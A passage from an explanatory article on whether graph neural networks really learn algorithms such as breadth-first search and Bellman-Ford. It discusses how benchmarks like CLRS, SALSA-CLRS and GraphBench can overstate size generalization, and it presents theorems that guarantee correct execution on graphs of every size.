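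The CLRS benchmark hides this kind of failure by supplying the number of steps, and that number may be wrong for the network. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* points out that two correct runs can reach the same solution in different numbers of steps, depending on the order in which they process the nodes. If the benchmark supplies the smaller number, a network that follows the longer run has to stop before it has finished.

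### Gradual and abrupt decline

The best network of 2019 lost accuracy gradually between 20 and 1,500 nodes. A gradual decline could come from imprecise arithmetic, because longer routes and more near-ties give small errors more chances to matter. It could also come from some false rules. For example, a rule that is correct only up to two edges from the source will lose accuracy gradually if the share of more distant nodes grows slowly with graph size.

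An average can also make an abrupt failure look gradual. Suppose a network is correct up to distance 16 from the source and always wrong beyond it. On lines of 17, 33 and 65 nodes with the source at one end, its node accuracy is 100%, 52% and 26%. Plotting accuracy against graph size would show a gradual decline, while plotting it against distance from the source would show a drop from 100% to 0% after distance 16. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi use a measure that reveals such drops. It is the largest distance up to which the network marks at least 95% of the nodes at each distance in the right round. One of their failing networks was exact until round 16, but by round 17 it had marked every node as reached.

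Where an abrupt break occurs is more informative than its abruptness. A network that fails as soon as graphs are larger than those in training has probably learned something specific to the training sizes. A break at a certain distance value suggests that the network handles only a limited range of numbers, and a break after a certain number of rounds suggests drift or a fault in stopping. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found breaks after a certain number of rounds in networks trained with the SALSA-CLRS benchmark's own code. Among networks that fit small graphs well, 3 of 7 with the GIN design and 1 of 10 with a design called PGN began to mark nodes too early. Each did so from nearly the same round on sparse mazes as on dense chains. One of them began in round 18 or 19 on 199 of 200 Delaunay graphs with 1,600 nodes. Tests on graphs where the search ends within 17 rounds would not have revealed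 that network's fault.

### Why failure does not prove that the algorithm is absent

Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, state the common assumption that a model that has learned an algorithm should return correct outputs even on inputs very different from its training data. If that is always true, a single wrong answer proves that the network has not learned the algorithm. This is correct if learning the algorithm means producing the same outputs, but a network that gives a wrong answer can still match the algorithm's operations within certain limits, as did the network that used 1,000 to stand for infinity.

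Some repairs are better evidence of this than others. A lookup table would also regain its accuracy if researchers lowered the degrees to those of the training graphs, because the patterns would be familiar again. Rescaling the edge weights is more informative, since the graphs keep their unfamiliar shape. Fixing the degree input in the breadth-first search networks is more informative still, because the repaired networks were exact on graphs far deeper than any in training.

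Bevilacqua and colleagues point out that many inputs of different sizes lead to the same next step of an algorithm. Bubble sort, which compares neighbouring items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, starts by swapping 2 and 1 in both the list 2, 1, 3 and the list 2, 1, 5, 3. They used such pairs in training to make a network's representations insensitive to the irrelevant additions, and report up to threefold improvements on larger inputs. The pairs could also help to show why a network fails. If it takes the wrong first step on the longer list, the added size is disrupting a single step. If it gets every single step right when it starts from a correct state, but fails over a whole run, its errors must be building up.

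A failure also shows a limit of one trained network, not of every network with the same design. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, three networks trained on the same matrix-multiplication task all had 99.5% accuracy at the training size, but on larger inputs some scored around 60% and others around 80%. On another task, finding the edges whose removal would split a graph, accuracy on larger graphs rose from about 30% to more than 90% after accuracy at the training size was already almost perfect. If the researchers had stopped training as soon as accuracy at the training size was almost perfect, they would have recorded a failure to generalize.

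## How can a large-graph test be passed without the algorithm, and which tests prevent it?

A network can do well on large graphs without having learned the algorithm if the test is easier than one would expect from the number of nodes. Most of these weaknesses are easy to fix, because researchers can generate test graphs of any shape and already know the right answers.

### More nodes without more steps

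A search spreads quickly through a random graph. If each node has about *c* neighbours, the search reaches about *c* nodes in the first round, *c*² in the second and *cᵏ* in round *k*. It has covered the graph when *cᵏ* is about *n*, so the typical distance between two nodes is roughly

$$\frac{\ln n}{\ln c}.$$

With a mean degree of 5, this gives 2.9 edges for 100 nodes and 4.3 for 1,000. A graph with ten times as many nodes therefore needs only one or two more rounds. The estimate assumes the search never reaches a node twice, but distances in sparse Erdős-Rényi graphs grow about this slowly.

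*SALSA-CLRS* points out that if the edge probability stays fixed instead, larger graphs are better connected. Distances can then shrink. With an edge probability of 0.5, a 16-node graph has on average about one pair of nodes more than two edges apart. At 64 nodes, only about one graph in 55,000 has such a pair, so the diameter is almost always 2. Breadth-first search then takes fewer rounds on the large test graphs than on many of the training graphs.

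*SALSA-CLRS* lowers the edge probability as graphs grow, to between one and two times (ln *n*)/*n*, just enough to keep them connected. The mean degree still rises, from about 4 at 16 nodes to about 11 at 1,600. By the formula above, the typical distance rises from about 2 to about 3, so a hundredfold increase in nodes adds about one round.

The benchmark also tests on Delaunay graphs and Watts-Strogatz graphs, which have longer routes. A Watts-Strogatz graph starts as a ring in which each node has edges to its 4, 6 or 8 nearest nodes, and then a small share of the edges are reconnected to a random node at one end. The table shows how often RecGNN, a network trained only on Erdős-Rényi graphs of up to 16 nodes, predicted the correct preceding node in breadth-first search.

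| Nodes | Erdős-Rényi | Watts-Strogatz | Delaunay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 160 | 99.5% | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| 1,600 | 99.2% | 82.1% | 55.6% |

Anyone who looked only at the Erdős-Rényi column would conclude that the network generalizes almost perfectly to graphs 100 times larger.

The contrast is even greater when the network has to return the number of edges from the source to the farthest node. At 800 nodes, a network with the PGN design was right on every Erdős-Rényi graph and on no Delaunay graph. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that this distance averages about 4 in Erdős-Rényi graphs of that size and 17 in Delaunay graphs, which may explain the difference. A 16-node training graph can easily have a distance of 4 but cannot have one of 17. The Erdős-Rényi test graphs therefore had fifty times as many nodes as the training graphs, but their answers stayed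 within the training range.

The remedy is to choose test graphs by distance as well as size. The graphs in this table all have about 1,000 nodes, but the number of rounds a search needs to cover them varies widely.

| Graph | Source | Neighbours per node | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős-Rényi, edge probability 0.5 | any node | about 500 | 2 |
| Binary tree | root | up to 3 | 9 |
| Grid, 32 by 32 | corner | up to 4 | 62 |
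| Path | one end | up to 2 | 1,023 |

Each family of graphs leaves some difficulty untested. Trees and paths have only one route between any two nodes, and a node in a grid receives at most four messages per step. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi used chains of dense groups, which combine long distances with high degrees. Grids are useful because their shape can change while the number of nodes stays the same. A 32 by 32 grid and a 2 by 512 grid both have 1,024 nodes, but the first has a diameter of 62 and the second has a diameter of 512. If a network succeeds on the first and fails on the second, the number of nodes cannot be the reason.

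### Nearly every node right, nearly every graph wrong

If errors were independent, a network with 99.9% node accuracy would get every node right in about 20% of 1,600-node graphs, and one with 99% node accuracy would do so in about one in ten million.

RecGNN's scores for breadth-first search on Erdős-Rényi graphs show how much the two measures can differ. The last column shows what graph accuracy would be if the errors were independent.

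| Nodes | Node accuracy | Graph accuracy | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 99.8% | 87.9% | 85% |
| 160 | 99.5% | 55.8% | 45% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| 1,600 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.0003% |

At 1,600 nodes, 99.2% node accuracy means an average of about 13 wrong nodes per graph. Graph accuracy on the larger graphs is low, but still higher than it would be if errors were independent. Errors may cluster in some graphs, leaving others with none. Or, since the scores are averages over five trained networks, some networks may have made far fewer mistakes than others.

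The clustering of errors is easier to see in another of the benchmark's tasks, finding a maximal independent set. This is a set in which no two nodes are neighbours and to which no other node can be added. On Delaunay graphs of 1,600 nodes, PGN had a node accuracy of 99.3% and got 17.4% of graphs completely right. If errors were independent, it would have got about 0.001% completely right. The five networks had similar node accuracies, so differences between them explain little of this gap. Clustering is plausible here because a wrong decision about one node changes the right decision for its neighbours.

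Graph accuracy should not replace node accuracy, because it falls with graph size even if the network gets no worse at each node. With independent errors at a constant rate of 0.1% per node, graph accuracy would be 98% at 16 nodes and 20% at 1,600. It is also not very informative close to zero. At 1,600 nodes, RecGNN's graph accuracy was 0.4% on Erdős-Rényi graphs and 0.0% on Delaunay graphs, but the network made about 13 mistakes per Erdős-Rényi graph and about 710 per Delaunay graph.

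Graph accuracy can also be too strict. A node often has several neighbours on equally short routes from the source. *SALSA-CLRS* gives nodes position values to break such ties and accepts only one neighbour as correct. A network that searched perfectly but broke ties badly would get almost no large graph right. Accepting any neighbour one edge closer to the source would be a fairer test of a claim about search. Reporting node accuracy, graph accuracy and the number of errors per graph together avoids most of these problems.

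### Common answers

Some tests reward a network for giving the same answer everywhere. In the 2026 *MINAR* tests, a rule that calls every node reachable scores 82%. A network that scores 95% on such a test has avoided 13 of the 18 percentage points of error that the rule makes, or 72%. More generally, the share of the rule's errors that a network avoids is

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}},$$

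where the baseline is the score of the best constant answer.

The problem is worst on connected graphs, where "reachable" is the right answer for every node. All graphs in *SALSA-CLRS* are connected, but its breadth-first search task avoids the problem because the model must predict each node's predecessor in the search. A test of reachability itself can use graphs with two connected components of equal size and put the source in one of them, so that a constant answer scores 50%.

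In published results on independent sets, networks with the GIN design classified 83.6% of nodes correctly on Erdős-Rényi graphs of 800 nodes, but their F1 score was only 29.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected nodes that belong to the set) and recall (the share of the set's nodes that were selected). A rule that selects nothing has an F1 of 0, yet its node accuracy is 80% if a fifth of the nodes belong to the set. A single network with exactly the published scores would have correctly selected only about 3% of all nodes, so its accuracy would be at most about 3 points higher than that of selecting nothing.

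Stable accuracy on larger graphs can also mislead when it was low to begin with. On Delaunay graphs, GIN's accuracy on depth-first search was 25.1% at 160 nodes and 23.2% at 1,600. Nodes in these graphs have fewer than six neighbours on average, so picking a neighbour at random would be right at least one time in six, and GIN's accuracy had little room to fall. GIN also got no graph completely right at either size, so this stability is not evidence of size generalization.

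Base rates often change with graph size, which can make a network look better on unfamiliar graphs. The *MINAR* networks were more accurate on the test set than in validation at finding bridges (edges whose removal splits the graph) and articulation points (nodes whose removal does the same). If bridges are rarer in the test graphs, a network that tends to answer "no" scores higher without doing anything differently.

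*GraphBench* generates Erdős-Rényi graphs with an edge probability of 0.11 for its bridge task. At 16 nodes, these graphs average about 13 edges and five nodes with just one neighbour, and the edge to that neighbour is always a bridge. At 128 nodes, fewer than one graph in 1,000 has a node with just one neighbour, and bridges of any kind are very rare. Answering "no" for every edge would therefore be almost perfect on the large graphs, despite being a poor rule on the small ones.

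This does not prove that base rates explain the *MINAR* results. Scoring the constant answer on both sets would test that directly. If its accuracy rises by as much as the network's, base rates are enough to explain the improvement. If it does no better on the test set, something else, such as shorter routes, must have made those graphs easier.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A network can also reach the right final answer through wrong intermediate states. In the 2019 comparison of aggregations, one attention network got 99.97% of the final reachability answers right on 100-node graphs, but its accuracy over all steps was 92.34%. Like the sum network, it marked some nodes as reached too early, and the final score does not count those errors.

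Even 92% may be less impressive than it sounds, because a network can score well without searching. Suppose a network marks every node as reached in the first round. On the five-node graph with edges S–A, S–B, A–B, B–C and C–D, it is right about three nodes in round 1, four in round 2 and all five in round 3, so it scores 12 out of 15, or 80%, over all steps. On a path of 100 nodes with the source at one end, the same network would score 51%. Scoring every step is therefore much better at exposing such a network on graphs where some nodes are many steps from the source.

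A network can score well on individual steps by changing nothing. For example, breadth-first search from one end of a 100-node path marks one new node per round. If each step of the test starts from the correct state, a network that copies this state gets 99 of the 100 nodes right. To prevent this, researchers can score the nodes that should change separately from those that should stay the same. They can also run the network on its own outputs and record the first round with an error.

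The choice of steps also matters. The hints in the CLRS benchmark are a compressed record of each textbook algorithm. Veličković and colleagues left out loops that a network can replace by looking at all nodes at once, and tried to make each recorded state predictable from the previous one with a single round of message passing. In textbook insertion sort, for example, a pointer moves back through the list one place at a time until it reaches the right position, but the benchmark records the whole movement as one step. A network that took the textbook's smaller steps would score badly against these hints, even though it would follow the original algorithm more closely.

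They also note that networks trained on hints usually depart from the target algorithm in subtle ways. Such a network has not matched the algorithm's steps, even if it always produces the same outputs. This is not always a defect, since the network may have found a method better suited to parallel computation.

For shortest paths, a network can also give correct final answers in this benchmark while computing wrong distances. Veličković and colleagues excluded numerical outputs because the score might depend on how a network represents numbers. The network therefore returns the preceding node on each route, and distances appear only among the hints. A network that doubles every distance still compares routes correctly, so it gets a perfect final score. The error matters to someone who wants to use the distances, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the network compares routes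 correctly.

More accurate intermediate steps do not guarantee more accurate final answers either. Bevilacqua and colleagues report that using hints in the usual way makes networks follow the algorithm's intermediate states more closely but has less effect on their final answers. They think this is probably because many networks receive the original input again at every step, which already improves final accuracy more than hints do. Tests therefore have to measure step accuracy and final accuracy separately.

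### Few graphs of one kind

The benchmarks have become more demanding. The table compares CLRS-30, the original dataset of the CLRS benchmark, with its two successors. The last column covers only the graph-algorithm part of GraphBench.

| | CLRS-30 | *SALSA-CLRS* | *GraphBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Tasks | 30 | 6 | 7, each at three levels of difficulty |
| Training examples per task | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
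| Nodes in training | 16 | 4 to 16 | 16 |
| Nodes in validation | 16 | 4 to 16 | 128 |
| Nodes in tests | 64 | 16 to 1,600 | 128 to 512 |
| Types of random graph in tests | mostly Erdős-Rényi | 3 | up to 6 |

For most algorithms, CLRS-30 has only 32 test examples. Each has 64 nodes, which gives 2,048 node answers in total, but answers from the same graph are not independent. Even if a network gets every node right in all 32 graphs, it could still fail on up to about 9% of graphs of the same kind, at 95% confidence. Each graph changes graph accuracy by about 3 points, so small differences between networks are weak evidence that one is better.

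This small test was still informative in 2022. A message-passing network with maximum aggregation scored over 90% on nearly all the algorithms at 16 nodes, but averaged only 44.99% at 64. Veličković and colleagues suspected that such a network could overfit to details like the size of the training graphs. By 2026, FloydNet averaged 96.64% on this benchmark's algorithms at 64 nodes. With scores this high, the kinds of graph the test leaves out matter more.

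Among other things, it largely leaves out distance. In the standard setup of 2022, most networks sent messages between all pairs of nodes and marked the pairs connected by an edge. Information could cross the whole graph in one round, so these networks did not have to carry it along long routes. This design's memory use also grows with the square of the number of nodes. *SALSA-CLRS* sends messages only along real edges, which makes tests at 1,600 nodes practical.

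*GraphBench*, from December 2025, adds much more variety in graph structure. At its easy level, networks train on three types of random graph and are tested on six. At the medium level, they train only on Erdős-Rényi graphs and are tested on the same six types. At the hard level, the training is the same, but the test contains only the other types. The number of nodes also increases eightfold between training and testing, so researchers can't tell which change caused a low score unless they also test the new types at 16 nodes.

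Its baseline networks did not extrapolate perfectly, but the designers found that they generalized too easily on minimum spanning trees, the task of Prim's algorithm, when training and test graphs came from generators with the same settings. They changed the settings to make the test harder. A test can therefore be too easy even with several graph types and eight times as many nodes, and its difficulty depends on choices that readers cannot see from a headline score.

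Testing on several types of graph does not rule out shortcuts either. In the bridge task, the Barabási-Albert graphs are built by adding each new node with a single edge, so they are trees and every edge is a bridge. In the Erdős-Rényi graphs of 128 nodes, almost none are. A network that recognised the type of graph from its node degrees could do well on both without checking whether any particular edge is a bridge. Reporting a separate score for each type, alongside the score from giving the same answer for every edge, would reveal this.

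Part of the argument from larger graphs is that a network trained on small graphs gets no feedback on large ones. This holds in CLRS-30, where researchers used 16-node validation graphs to decide when to stop training. In *GraphBench*, the validation graphs have 128 nodes and come from the same mixture of types as the test graphs, so researchers who use them to choose among networks or training settings are selecting for success on large graphs. This is a sensible way to find a network that works, but it makes success at 128 nodes weaker evidence that training on small graphs was enough to produce the algorithm. Tests at 512 nodes are less affected.

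The number of trained networks matters too. On Dijkstra's algorithm, in Erdős-Rényi graphs with 1,600 nodes, RecGNN averaged 60.6% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points. PGN averaged 92.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Some RecGNN runs must have done much better than others, so the average doesn't show how well any particular network did. A claim that a network has learned an algorithm is about one set of trained parameters, so the scores of individual runs are more useful than their average.

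### Changes that should make no difference

Another kind of test changes the input in a way that would not affect the algorithm. It can use pairs of inputs for which the algorithm takes the same next step, which Bevilacqua and colleagues used in training. Researchers run the network on a graph and on an enlarged version of it, then compare its states at the original nodes after each round. If the network follows the algorithm, the enlargement should not change what it does at those nodes.

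Such a test doesn't require knowing the correct answers for the enlarged graph, and it separates size from difficulty. A 16-node graph can gain 10,000 nodes while the search through its original part still takes the same number of rounds. If the network's answers for that part change, the added nodes caused the change.

For breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and several other graph algorithms, Bevilacqua and colleagues add a group of nodes that is disconnected from the original graph. For algorithms based on depth-first search, they pick a step at which the search first enters a node, and attach new nodes to that node. All steps up to that one stay the same, but later steps may differ because the search may continue into the new nodes.

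A test should only use changes to the input that leave the compared steps of the algorithm exactly the same. For their sorting algorithms, Bevilacqua and colleagues add items to the end of the list, and they note that this leaves the whole run unchanged only for insertion sort. Such approximations may do no harm in training, but the real algorithm could fail a test that compared whole runs of heapsort, because heapsort first arranges all the items into a tree.

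A network that sends messages only along edges will pass the separate-group test whatever it has learned, because an unconnected group cannot influence the original nodes. The test is informative only if part of the design depends on the whole graph, such as messages between all pairs of nodes, an average over all nodes, or index values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which move closer together when nodes are added.

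For other networks, the additions have to be connected to the original graph. Suppose 100 new nodes are attached to D in the five-node graph. Breadth-first search still reaches A and B in round 1, C in round 2 and D in round 3. In the leaky sum network, with its leak of 0.02 and threshold of 0.59, D receives 101 messages of 0.02 in the first round. They add up to 2.02, which is above the threshold, so the network marks D as reached two rounds too early. A maximum network with the same leak passes the test. The test therefore detects sensitivity to degree without making the search longer.

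Indirect evidence suggests that ordinary networks are too sensitive to irrelevant additions. Bevilacqua and colleagues trained their networks to ignore such additions, but they also added reversed pointers, which are extra hints that record which other nodes point to each node. The table shows accuracy, measured by an F1 score, on inputs larger than those in training. Strongly connected components are groups of nodes that can all reach each other along one-way edges.

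| Algorithm | Original network | With reversed pointers | With reversed pointers and invariance training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly connected components | 38.53% | 31.40% | 76.79% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 46.51% | 46.28% | 72.23% |
| Heapsort | 32.12% | 49.13% | 95.16% |
| Bellman-Ford | 96.67% | 95.02% | 95.54% |

On the first three algorithms, most or all of the gain came with the invariance training. This suggests that irrelevant additions had been disturbing the networks, although the extra training objective may also have helped in other ways. Bellman-Ford did not improve, but its score was already high. A network trained this way should be tested on different changes, or on much larger ones. In training, the enlarged inputs had at most one node more than the largest original input, so adding thousands of nodes would still be an informative test.

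Invariance tests are not enough by themselves, because a network that always gives the same answer passes all of them. The rule that answers 2 for every node that is not a neighbour of the source also passes when new nodes are attached to D, because it answers 2 for D both before and after, although the true distance is 3. Researchers therefore also need tests in which the correct answer should change. Removing the edge B–C from the five-node graph makes C and D unreachable, but the rule still answers 2 for both. Such tests work best on sparse graphs, where removing one edge can change the answer for many nodes, whereas in a dense Erdős-Rényi graph it rarely changes more than one or two distances from the source.

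## Can correctness at every size be established without testing every size?

Testing any finite set of graphs leaves infinitely many others unchecked. A proof can cover all of them, but it must rest on a condition that someone can verify in finite time, such as a trained network's error on a few small graphs. Since 2025, several groups have proved theorems that use such a condition to draw conclusions about graphs of every size.

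### Eight graphs for five parameters

Nerem and colleagues begin with the five-parameter network whose new distance at a node *v* is

$$\sigma\Big(r\,\min_{u}\,\sigma\big(p\,x_u+q\,w_{uv}+s\big)+b\Big),$$

where σ is ReLU, $x_u$ is a neighbour's distance and each node counts as its own neighbour. Apart from some cases with negative parameters, this is the Bellman-Ford update whenever *rp* = 1, *rq* = 1 and *rs* + *b* = 0.

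Eight small graphs are enough to force these conditions. All are paths with the source at one end, and the network has to perform one update on each.

| Graphs | Edge weights | Distances before | Correct distances after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four one-edge paths | *a* = 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 0, ∞ | 0, *a* |
| Four two-edge paths | *a* = 10, 12, 14 or 16, then 0 | 0, *a*, ∞ | 0, *a*, *a* |

On a one-edge path, the end node receives two messages. Its own is σ(*p*β + *s*), where β is the large number that stands for infinity, and the source's is σ(*qa* + *s*). The output does not depend on the weight *a* if the end node's own message is smaller, or if the source's message is smaller but ReLU has set it to 0. Each of these two cases can give the right output for at most one of the four weights. That leaves at least two weights for which the output is *rqa* + *rs* + *b*, a straight line in *a*. The only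 straight line that returns two different numbers unchanged has slope 1 and offset 0, so *rq* = 1 and *rs* + *b* = 0.

The same argument works for the two-edge paths, where *a* is the neighbour's distance and the edge weight is 0, and it gives *rp* = 1.

The eight graphs also rule out the problematic negative parameters. If *p*, *q* and *r* were all negative, taking the minimum would select the largest candidate, and the end node's output would be the same for all four weights. If only *s* were negative, the source's distance would rise above 0.

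A trained network never fits its examples perfectly, so the theorem allows for small errors. If the error at every node of the eight graphs is below ε/20, for some ε below 1, then one update on any graph gives a value between (1 − ε)*d* − ε and (1 + ε)*d* + ε, where *d* is the correct value. With errors below 0.0005, for example, ε is 0.01, and a distance of 500 comes out between 494.99 and 505.01, even though the largest distance in the eight graphs is 16.

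This works because the form of the function is known in advance. Five correct answers from Flanagan's machine did not prove that the sixth would be correct, but two would have been enough if the tester had known that the machine computed a straight line.

### The theorem for larger networks

Realistic networks have far more than five parameters, too many for a few small graphs to determine. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty for every parameter that is not zero:

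$$\text{loss} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta \times \text{number of nonzero parameters}.$$

The theorem concerns a network with minimum aggregation and *L* layers that learns *K* steps of Bellman-Ford, where *L* is at least *K*. In each layer, *M* and *U* are feedforward networks with *m* layers each. Let *P* = *mL* + *mK* + *K*, and let *R* be the number of nodes in the training graphs that have a finite distance at the start. If the training graphs include a particular small set, η is below 1/(2*RP*), and the loss is within some ε < η of its minimum, then on every graph the network's output at each node is between 1 − *R*ε and 1 + *R*ε times the correct *K*-step distance.

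The graph may have any number of nodes and any shape. Its edge weights only have to be non-negative and add up to less than the stand-in for infinity. The bound derived in the preprint's appendix is 2*R*ε instead of *R*ε, but this does not affect the argument.

For two steps, two layers and *m* = 1, *P* is 6. Since ε is below η, *R*ε is below 1/12, so any network that meets the conditions is within 8.3% of the correct two-step distances, or within 16.7% using the appendix's figure. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss computes these distances exactly.

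### Why a low loss forces the algorithm

The proof first shows that *P* nonzero parameters are enough to run *K* steps of Bellman-Ford exactly. With *m* = 1, each of the *K* working layers needs two nonzero parameters in *M*, one for the neighbour's distance and one for the edge weight, and every layer needs one in *U*.

The second step uses two training graphs to show that a network with fewer nonzero parameters must make large errors. One graph is a single edge of weight 1, whose ends have distances 0 and 1. If the output of any layer of *U* does not depend on its input, both nodes get the same value there. Because the graph is symmetric, they keep equal values in all later layers and cannot match both distances. So *U* needs at least one nonzero parameter in each of its own layers.

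The other graph has two rows of *K* + 1 nodes, with the source at the start of the first row. Edges along a row have weight 0, and edges from a node to the next position in the other row have weight 1. After *K* steps, the last node of the first row has distance 0 and the last node of the second row has distance 1. But both nodes have one edge of each weight to the previous position, so a layer can separate them only if it combines each neighbour's value with the weight of the connecting edge. Each such layer separates the rows one position further, so the network needs *K* such layers.

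A network that gives two of these nodes the same output has an average error of at least 1/*R*. The penalty for *P* parameters is less than half of that, so a network that uses fewer parameters but gets these graphs wrong has a higher loss than a correct network with *P* parameters. Since ε is smaller than η, even one unnecessary parameter would push the loss out of the permitted range. A network that meets the conditions therefore has exactly *P* nonzero parameters.

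With so few parameters, only one number per node can pass from layer to layer. The third step reduces the whole network to *K* updates of the form

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u}\big(h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, w_{uv}\big),$$

which leaves only the 2*K* numbers μ₁ to μ_K and ν₁ to ν_K to determine.

The rest of the training set determines them. It consists of paths with *K* + 1 edges, on which the first edge has weight *a*, one later edge has weight *b*, and all others have weight 0. The distance after the first edge is already filled in, so *K* steps remain. If *b* is on the edge that the signal crosses in round *k*, the output at the far end is

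$$a\,(\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_K) + b\,\nu_k\,(\mu_k\mu_{k+1}\cdots\mu_K),$$

and the correct answer is *a* + *b*. Comparing two paths that differ only in *a* shows that the first product is close to 1. Comparing two that differ only in *b* shows the same for the second. As with the five-parameter network, some values of *a* may tell us nothing, because the smallest message came from the wrong node. This can happen for at most *K* of the 2*K* + 1 values used with each *b*, so at least one value works for both.

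The last step tracks the network's values round by round on an arbitrary graph. After round *k*, they are close to the Bellman-Ford distances divided by $\mu_{k+1}\cdots\mu_K$. For *K* = 2, for example, the network might double the distances in the first round and halve them in the second.

The proof fixes the network's parameters, so it establishes more than correct outputs. The intermediate states match those of Bellman-Ford once we divide them by one constant per round, and the network performs the same operations, adding the edge weight and keeping the smallest result. For *K* steps, such a network has learned Bellman-Ford in all three senses, up to small errors and rescaling.

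### Only K steps

In the abstract of their March 2025 preprint, Nerem and colleagues claim that these networks extrapolate to arbitrary shortest-path problems. In the version published at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, they claim only that the network implements *K* steps, which is what the theorem supports.

Researchers can cover longer routes by feeding the network's output back in as its next input. A two-step network needs 50 passes for a route of 100 edges. If the loss is exactly minimal, every pass and the final result are exact. Otherwise, the permitted errors compound. If each pass can be 1% too high, the distance after 50 passes can be 64% too high.

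Gradient descent also cannot minimise the theorem's loss directly, because the loss includes the number of nonzero parameters, which changes in jumps and gives no direction for improvement. The researchers instead trained with a penalty on the sum of the parameters' absolute values. They then calculated the theorem's loss, which can certify a network however its parameters were found. They report that the penalised networks met the theorem's conditions, but *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* notes that nothing guarantees ordinary training will find parameters that do.

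### A flat error curve and a repeated network

Nerem and colleagues trained a two-layer network on two steps of Bellman-Ford, once with the penalty and once without. They tested both versions on Erdős-Rényi graphs with an average degree of 5. The table shows the average relative error after one pass (two steps) and after three passes (six steps).

| Network and number of passes | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
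|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, one pass | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| No penalty, three passes | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Penalty, one pass | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Penalty, three passes | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

After one pass, one network is five to seven times less accurate than the other, but neither network's error rises with graph size. Judged only by how accuracy changes with size, the two would seem to generalize equally well.

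Almost any fixed two-layer rule would have a flat error curve here, so the flatness does not depend on what the networks have learned. For each node, a two-layer network uses only the part of the graph within two edges. With an average degree of 5, this part looks much the same in a graph of 100 nodes as in one of 1,000. The larger graph therefore gives the network more problems of the same kind and similar difficulty.

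Repeating the network makes the task harder because it has to work on its own slightly wrong outputs. A 2% error compounded over three passes would grow to about 6%, which is close to the 0.0617 measured at 100 nodes. On the larger graphs, the error without the penalty grew more than this. With the penalty, it stayed below half a percent, as we would expect if the parameters were close to the exact solution. The penalised network's parameters also support this, because they approached a pattern that multiplies distances by a constant in the first layer and divides by the same constant in the second. Other researchers have since found a circuit, a small part that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, in a network trained by the same recipe.

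The two networks' error also differed when the graph structure changed. On a mixed set of short cycles, complete graphs of up to 200 nodes and dense Erdős-Rényi graphs, the error after a single pass was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

Checking only whether errors grow with repetition can miss inaccuracy too. The researchers also trained a two-layer network on a single Bellman-Ford step without the penalty. Its error fell from about 0.056 after one pass to between 0.007 and 0.010 after three, perhaps because later passes replaced bad values with better ones, as Bellman-Ford does with its provisional distances. But its error was still about five to seven times that of its penalised counterpart. The researchers did not report how much the errors vary between training runs.

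### Covering every graph with finitely many examples

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wittig and colleagues presented a theorem that applies to many algorithms. It requires that the outputs of the network and of the algorithm change only at a limited rate as the input changes, and that every possible input be close to at least one example in a finite training set.

Let *f* be the network, *f\** the algorithm, *x* any input and $x_i$ the nearest training example. Then

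$$|f(x)-f^*(x)| \le |f(x)-f(x_i)| + |f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i)-f^*(x)|.$$

The first and third terms are small because *x* and $x_i$ are close together, and the middle term is the training error. If both functions change by at most 5 per unit of distance, every input is within 0.01 of an example, and the error on each example is at most 0.02, then the error on any input is at most 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.12.

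To keep the first term small, Wittig and colleagues penalise the network during training if its rate of change could exceed the algorithm's. The network's true rate is hard to calculate, so they use an upper bound computed from its parameters.

A finite set of examples can approximate graphs of every size if, for example, a network performs one round with minimum aggregation and all candidate distances lie between 0 and 10. Rounding each distance to the nearest 0.1 changes it by at most 0.05 and leaves 101 possible values. A minimum depends on which values occur, not on how often, so even a node with a million neighbours can be described by a subset of these 101 values. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ such subsets, which is finite but too many for any real training set to contain. This reasoning fails for a plain sum if degrees have no upper limit.

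The theorem covers PageRank, *K*-step Bellman-Ford and problems that can be rewritten as shortest-path problems. One example is the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each node of the rewritten graph represents the number of items considered and the total weight taken so far, and each edge represents taking or leaving the next item. A higher weight limit makes the graph larger without adding steps, so the guarantee covers any limit, but the number of items must stay bounded because more items require more steps.

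A guarantee for a fixed number of rounds is nearly a guarantee for all of PageRank, because the later rounds change the scores very little on graphs of any size. This doesn't hold for Bellman-Ford, which may not reach a distant node until a later round.

The covering theorem shows that a network's outputs approximate the algorithm's, but not that the network follows the same steps. A network that had memorised the right answer for each of the 10³⁰ sets, and whose outputs changed smoothly between them, would satisfy the same error bound as one that takes a minimum.

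### A smaller training set, and some impossible tasks

For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues replace the enormous cover with *K* + 1 explicitly constructed path graphs, whereas the training set in the earlier theorem by Nerem and colleagues grows roughly with the square of *K*. If the loss is within ε < 1/2 of its minimum, the error for a *K*-step distance *d* is at most ε(*d* + 1) on any graph. With ε = 0.01, a distance of 100 is off by at most 1.01.

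The new penalty is a weighted sum of the parameters' absolute values, so gradient descent can minimise the loss directly. But the theorem requires exactly *K* layers and allows the aggregation to output only one number per node. The penalty's strength and the edge weights in the training graphs also grow exponentially with *K*. The researchers acknowledge that this may be prohibitive in some settings and outline ways around it.

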